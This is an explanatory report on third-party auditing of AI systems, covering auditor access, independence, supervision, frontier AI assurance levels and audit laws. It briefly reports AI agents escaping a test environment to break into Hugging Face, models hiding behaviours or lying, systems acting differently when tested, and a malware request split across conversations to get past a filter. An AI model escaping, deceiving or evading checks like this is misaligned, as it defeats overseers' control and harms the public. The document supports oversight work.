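Better supervision can reduce the first problem and better criteria the second. Only clearer communication helps with the third.

The gap is probably wider for AI than for company accounts, because people don't agree on what an AI audit is. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warned that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify and may make harm worse. In the review of system audits, over 66% were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* concludes that these audits look more like evaluations than formal audits.

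Even "third-party" has no fixed meaning. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party" auditors to mean consultancies that a developer hires, including the four largest accounting firms. Accountants would call such a firm independent if it met their code of ethics.

A loan applicant usually sees only the claim on the website, even if the audit report explains all this.

### What more access reveals

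An auditor's conclusion also depends on how much of the system the auditor can see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
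- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it calculates while handling an input), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets information about the model's development and use, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

The main argument against relying on black-box tests is that a system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box test can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no number of queries can prove there are none. With white-box access, the auditor can search much more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer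 suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers for signs of this. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers this way. A black-box auditor also can't test a model separately from its filters, and so can't tell whether the model is harmless or a filter is blocking its harmful answers.

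This argument shows what an auditor could do with more access, but not how many more faults the auditor would find. Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of more access on three tasks by training neural networks to act as auditors and varying their access, the amount of data and the size of the auditing network. The scores in the last two rows run from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect.

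| Audit task | Result with outputs only | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions (1,650 small models) | Already accurate with enough data and a large auditing network | Reduces the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect whether a reported answer belongs to the auditor's query (1,500 small models) | 0.50, regardless of the amount of data | Raises the score to about 0.69 on average |
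| Detect lies by four large language models | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer; 0.98 with 3,000 |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is just the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. To compare approval rates at SmartLoan, an auditor should ask for more applications before asking for the model's weights. But outputs alone may be useless if the auditor doubts that they are genuine.

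An auditor who can look inside a model still needs to know what to look for. Access helped the auditing network much less on cases unlike those it was trained on. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, more access lowered the score.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can identify behaviours that researchers have hidden in language models. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. The best black-box tools, which helped the agent question the model systematically, did better than any white-box tool.

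The strongest evidence for black-box audits comes from much simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, so that a patient's predicted risk fell from 50% in the original model to 27% in the copy. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times using only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes.

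The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the audited model. A person would therefore have to check roughly eleven reports per audit. The audited models had only 25 inputs, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that accepts any text. A script written to find these kinds of flaw also found all 24, so the language model's main advantage was that nobody had to tell it what to look for.

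*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum, because outputs are direct evidence of how the particular system behaves, and examines when an auditor needs more. The experiments suggest that this depends on the claim being tested. Outputs can be enough to compare approval rates, but they only weakly support a claim that a language model has no hidden harmful behaviour. Systems and auditees may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

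More access helps only if auditors use it. The Digital Services Act gives auditors broad access rights, but some still declined to judge whether companies had met important duties.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies resist giving auditors more access partly because someone could steal the model or learn how it works. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. A company can let auditors run tests on its servers without copying the weights, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises. Contracts and laws can also punish leaks. The researchers cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, as evidence that outsiders can work on sensitive sites.

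Some safeguards for company secrets can interfere with an audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would protect secrets but could make an evaluator more dependent on a single client. Readers may also need information that a company considers secret to judge a risk, which leads to arguments about what to remove from the report.

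### Who pays the auditor?

The auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a firm earns €200,000 a year from auditing SmartLoan and €600,000 from advising it on other matters. An adverse conclusion could cost the firm €800,000 a year, while a lenient one costs nothing unless somebody discovers the fault. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites precedents in other fields where auditors were compromised because the auditee selected, paid or employed them. In some cases, non-disclosure agreements let the auditee decide whether anyone else saw the findings.

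A large audit firm also has reason to be honest, since it needs a good reputation to keep its other clients. This incentive is strongest when outsiders eventually learn which audits were bad. They often learn of accounting errors when a company restates its profits or collapses, but a rejected applicant may never learn that SmartLoan's model was at fault.

Rules can remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full control over what they write. It also says AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

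These conditions don't remove the fear of losing the client. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism of the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, which he says can't stop companies from using future access to influence an evaluation. He says it also doesn't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He identifies ways evaluators could come under pressure but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

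Assessors may have to negotiate with a company for access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the four outside assessors OpenAI signed in November 2026, but says they got less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. An assessor without a legal right to access can accept what the company offers or leave.

Selling advice adds a self-review threat. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (2026), a study of American cybersecurity assessors, cites earlier research showing that assurance schemes often struggle to separate verification from advice. When auditors find a fault, clients understandably want them to explain how to fix it. Kim and colleagues even make concrete recommendations part of their framework, because they want assurance to improve systems.

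### Competence and supervision

An honest auditor can lack the skills for the job. Third-party auditors in American aviation must complete training in a specific quality standard, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. AI auditors have no comparable general requirement, although ISO/IEC 42006 sets one for certifiers of management systems. An auditor who is a good accountant may not recognise data leakage, and one who is a good engineer may not know how to assess whether a control worked all year.

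Buyers can't easily judge an auditor's skills. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expect traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital to largely shape AI auditing practices. Firms may then offer audits that they can repeat cheaply for many clients, whether or not the audits suit each client's system.

Most AI auditors also have no supervisor for this work. Accreditation bodies check many ISO certifiers, but anyone can offer other kinds of "AI audit" without a licence that could be revoked. Even the BSI, the German government agency behind the AIC4 catalogue, neither selects the auditors who use it nor reviews their reports. It warns customers that a report's value depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence, which leaves them to check both.

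### The Wirecard case

Supervision has limits, as the German payments company Wirecard showed. The accounting firm EY gave clean opinions on Wirecard's accounts for years, including 2018. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but the banks said the documents for those accounts were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

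According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without directly asking a Singapore bank about large sums the bank supposedly held for Wirecard. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. AI auditors run the same risk if they accept an export of SmartLoan's decision log without comparing it with records from the company that hosts the system or with the letters applicants received.

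Several bodies supervised Wirecard or its auditor. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, directly supervised Wirecard's bank but treated the parent as a technology company. When journalists reported suspicious transactions in 2019, BaFin temporarily banned new bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of the journalists. A private panel with very few staff was still examining the company's accounts when Wirecard collapsed. A separate authority supervised the auditor, EY. In 2023, almost three years after the collapse, it fined EY €500,000 and barred the firm from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

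A differently designed audit had flagged problems earlier. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in 2019 to investigate the press allegations, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it couldn't verify much of the revenue supposedly earned through business partners. KPMG had specific allegations to test and no earlier opinions of its own to defend.

Supervision may still prevent some frauds by making auditors and companies fear an inspection, although nobody can count frauds that never happened. The authority could also punish EY, which would be difficult with an unlicensed AI auditor. But the supervisors' responsibilities were divided, and the penalty came far too late for investors. In 2021, Germany responded by giving BaFin more power over company accounts, tightening the rules on changing auditors and on auditors selling advice, and raising the limits on auditors' liability.

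### Which remedies would help?

Accreditation would help buyers find competent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of the most capable models, with several tiers and specialist endorsements. But accreditation does little about conflicts of interest. EY, for example, was licensed when it audited Wirecard. Strict entry rules could also exclude academics and campaign groups, who often examine systems that no company would pay them to audit.

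An oversight board could inspect finished audits and punish auditors for bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise auditors of listed companies. The board would need the auditors' working papers and enough experts to repeat some of their tests. Waiting for a scandal before inspecting an audit would repeat one of the failures of the Wirecard case.

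Changing who pays the auditor is among the best-supported reforms, though the evidence comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with pollution audits of several hundred factories. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell from it how much the payment alone mattered.

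The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation, funding and independence in AI evaluation. Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, because measuring chimney smoke is a standard task, while few firms can test a frontier model. A pool of qualified auditors is more realistic for common systems such as hiring tools and credit models.

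Liability gives auditors a reason to work carefully, but it can also make them reluctant to state conclusions. Some auditors under the Digital Services Act may have withheld conclusions partly because they feared liability. A law could reduce this problem by making auditors liable for careless tests and false statements while protecting those who followed recognised practice but turned out to be wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends legal protection for good-faith audits that follow established best practices.

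Publishing audit reports is probably the easiest improvement. It lets outsiders compare audits, as researchers did with the European platform reports, and see where two firms understood the same duty differently. Digital Government Hub's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a summary of the 2022 survey, reports a consensus for publishing results and making independent audits mandatory. The published report should at least include the criteria, the scope, the auditor's access and the fees for other services. None of this requires disclosing a model's weights, so trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold it.

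## Can these standards cover the most capable AI models?

An accountant could in principle apply ISAE 3000 to any AI system, including the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are much harder to audit than SmartLoan's credit model, which does one job that an auditor can measure.

A frontier model may write software, summarise medical records and advise teenagers, often through other companies' products. Good results on medical summaries are weak evidence that it writes good software. A hospital can have an auditor examine how it uses the model, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, that audit would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model itself.

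Some risks also arise inside the company before release. A thief could copy a model's weights while the developer is still testing it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 had escaped from a test environment. An audit that starts just before release would come too late to help prevent either.

Accepted criteria for severe risks are scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model gives dangerous help with fewer than one in a million chemistry questions. By the rule of three, this takes about three million random questions without a failure. Attackers don't choose their questions at random, and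 there is no agreement on whether one in a million is low enough. The models are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### An audit of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes in detail how to deal with these problems. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and it mainly concerns models whose weights the developer keeps private. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

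The proposal covers four categories of risk and compares them with existing rules:

| Risk | Example | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model for a cyberattack | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
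| Information security | Someone steals a model's weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

Brundage and his co-authors checked these categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the list fits past incidents, but it can't show whether the list will fit a new kind of disaster. The proposal deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

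The auditor examines the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. Suppose a developer called Northlight has an auditor test its public chatbot, and the auditor finds nothing seriously wrong. But the auditor never saw an unreleased model that Northlight's engineers use, which can change the company's own code. A week later, an employee loosens the chatbot's filter because it was blocking harmless questions, and some harmful answers now get through. The chatbot refuses to write a complete piece of malware, but a criminal gets it to write the parts in separate conversations. A thief then copies the weights from a poorly protected server and runs the model without any filter.

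The proposal uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a part as the whole. To avoid it, auditors would examine Northlight's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because computing time that the company can't account for may point to an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff tend to cut corners.

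### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are the authors' own rough and very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's word | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Heavy: the auditor takes most statements at face value | In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
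| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Moderate: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Low: the auditor verifies all important evidence, but assumes that the monitoring works | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
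| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Almost none: the conclusion should hold even if the company tries to cheat | The company obeyed agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can miss a dangerous ability that only a skilled tester could bring out. An AAL-2 audit can miss a secret training run. At AAL-3, a company could still deceive its auditors by tampering with the monitoring, and at AAL-4 it would need a method of evasion that nobody had thought of.

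The authors place the best practice of the time at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in 2027 if developers, governments and others soon started investing heavily. Several authors work for organisations that assess frontier models and would benefit from more audits, though their low rating of current practice does not make those organisations look good.

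AAL-1's name suggests the accountants' limited assurance, and its example conclusion has the same negative wording. But even in a limited assurance engagement, ISAE 3000 doesn't let a company's statements replace other evidence the practitioner could reasonably expect to get. An auditor who takes most of Northlight's statements at face value might therefore be unable to give any conclusion under the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

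Reasonable assurance has no exact counterpart among the four levels. An accountant can give reasonable assurance on one narrow claim, such as that Northlight tested every model before release in 2026. The AALs combine confidence with scope, so an auditor moves up partly by examining more of the company. AAL-3 comes closest to reasonable assurance in confidence but requires far more access than the accountant would need for that one claim. AAL-4 goes beyond anything in ISAE 3000. The paper that proposes the AALs borrows the idea for this level from the verification of arms control treaties, and suggests that it might one day be needed for an agreement between the United States and China.

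### The first audits

According to the proposal, an early example of an AAL-1 audit is METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about parts of the argument. Outsiders also reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released. Both reviews were narrow, so they don't support conclusions about either company as a whole.

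Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside tests can be useful. But in December 2025 most outside evaluators could still only send queries to a model, and few assessments looked at how a company made decisions.

The later investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined a company's conduct, but the researchers had less access in some respects than a typical AAL-1 audit provides, because they couldn't query the main model involved.

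Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so an auditor hired in December could start before those standards exist.

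### What the law requires

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can go without the outside evaluation in some cases, for example if they can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. Evaluating a model is narrower than auditing the company.

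California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't require an audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify what they say. They think California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. New York's amended RAISE Act has much the same structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

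Illinois went further in July 2026 with a yearly audit that has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

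The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accountancy, that phrase usually refers to the rules for auditing company accounts, and no comparable rules exist for frontier models. The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but lets the developer forbid note-taking or copying. An auditor who can't keep copies may later struggle to show the evidence for a conclusion.

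California has started to develop the missing rules for auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that under one new law, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for AI verification organisations. Another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

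### Compliance and adequacy

Under the Illinois law, an auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets the threshold. Suppose Northlight's framework calls for extra safeguards only if a model can plan a complete attack with a biological weapon. If a model can help with four of the five steps, Northlight can release it without those safeguards and still get a clean report. IDW PS 861, the German accountants' standard, has a similar weakness because management proposes the criteria.

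The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would add an outside judgement of whether the framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, considers this more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into law.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|
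| Developers covered | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Question for the outsider | Did the developer comply with the law, including its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
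| Licence for the outsider | No | No | Yes, from a federal official |
| Frequency | Yearly, from January 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |

All three apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to.

The bill's verifiers would also examine models that a company uses only internally. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. That would deal with much of the problem of audit opinions going out of date, provided the verifier noticed the change. Verifiers would also have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

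The test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Northlight's model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 10% and the expected loss $20 billion, though few people would accept such a risk. Two verifiers could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten. The bill leaves each verifier to propose its own methods when it applies for a licence, so consistency would depend largely on the official who grants licences and sets minimum requirements for assessments.

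### Proposals from the developers

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), they would periodically evaluate a developer and its models, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. They would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier identifies the risk, which could be weeks before the assessment is complete.

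In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further measures, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. These evaluators could see a risky internal use as it happened, while a yearly auditor might find it months later in the records.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI, in a blueprint published in June, wants Congress to adopt the main state laws, including Illinois's, as federal law and then override the states. OpenAI also wants a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models.

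### Are these audits too weak?

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator could therefore find a serious weakness that the government had no power to act on. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise part of the draft.

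Even the stronger proposals, such as the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, do not require a favourable report before release. If a developer releases a model in February and replaces it in August, a yearly audit in December comes too late to protect the first model's users. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead calls for mandatory checks before release, by CAISI or private verifiers.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might make them more willing to state clear conclusions, but the threat of losing their licence would have to replace liability as a reason to be careful.

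In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, for instance, Northlight could point to a clean compliance report even if the auditor never judged whether the company's framework was adequate. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a loophole in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors could bring it business, but the accord's commitments leave her question open.

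### Do they entrench large companies?

Others object that audits favour the companies that can most easily afford them. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

The audit fee alone is unlikely to keep competitors out. A developer covered by the Illinois law has revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of its revenue. In the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, the same fee would be at most 0.3% of a developer's average yearly AI spending. Staff time to prepare for an audit would add to the cost, but smaller developers are exempt from the audits.

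A shortage of auditors could be a bigger obstacle. If only a few firms can examine a frontier model, the largest developers may book them first. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first licensed verifier has capacity. The Act also requires the government to report yearly on the market for verifiers.

Large developers can also influence the rules. Late amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Such changes can be sensible, since developers know their systems best, and an advocacy group and a state agency had also raised concerns. Developers' influence is a greater risk with a federal law that overrides state laws.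 The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic-risk audits, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If developers persuaded Congress to weaken the federal audit, Illinois could no longer require a stricter one.
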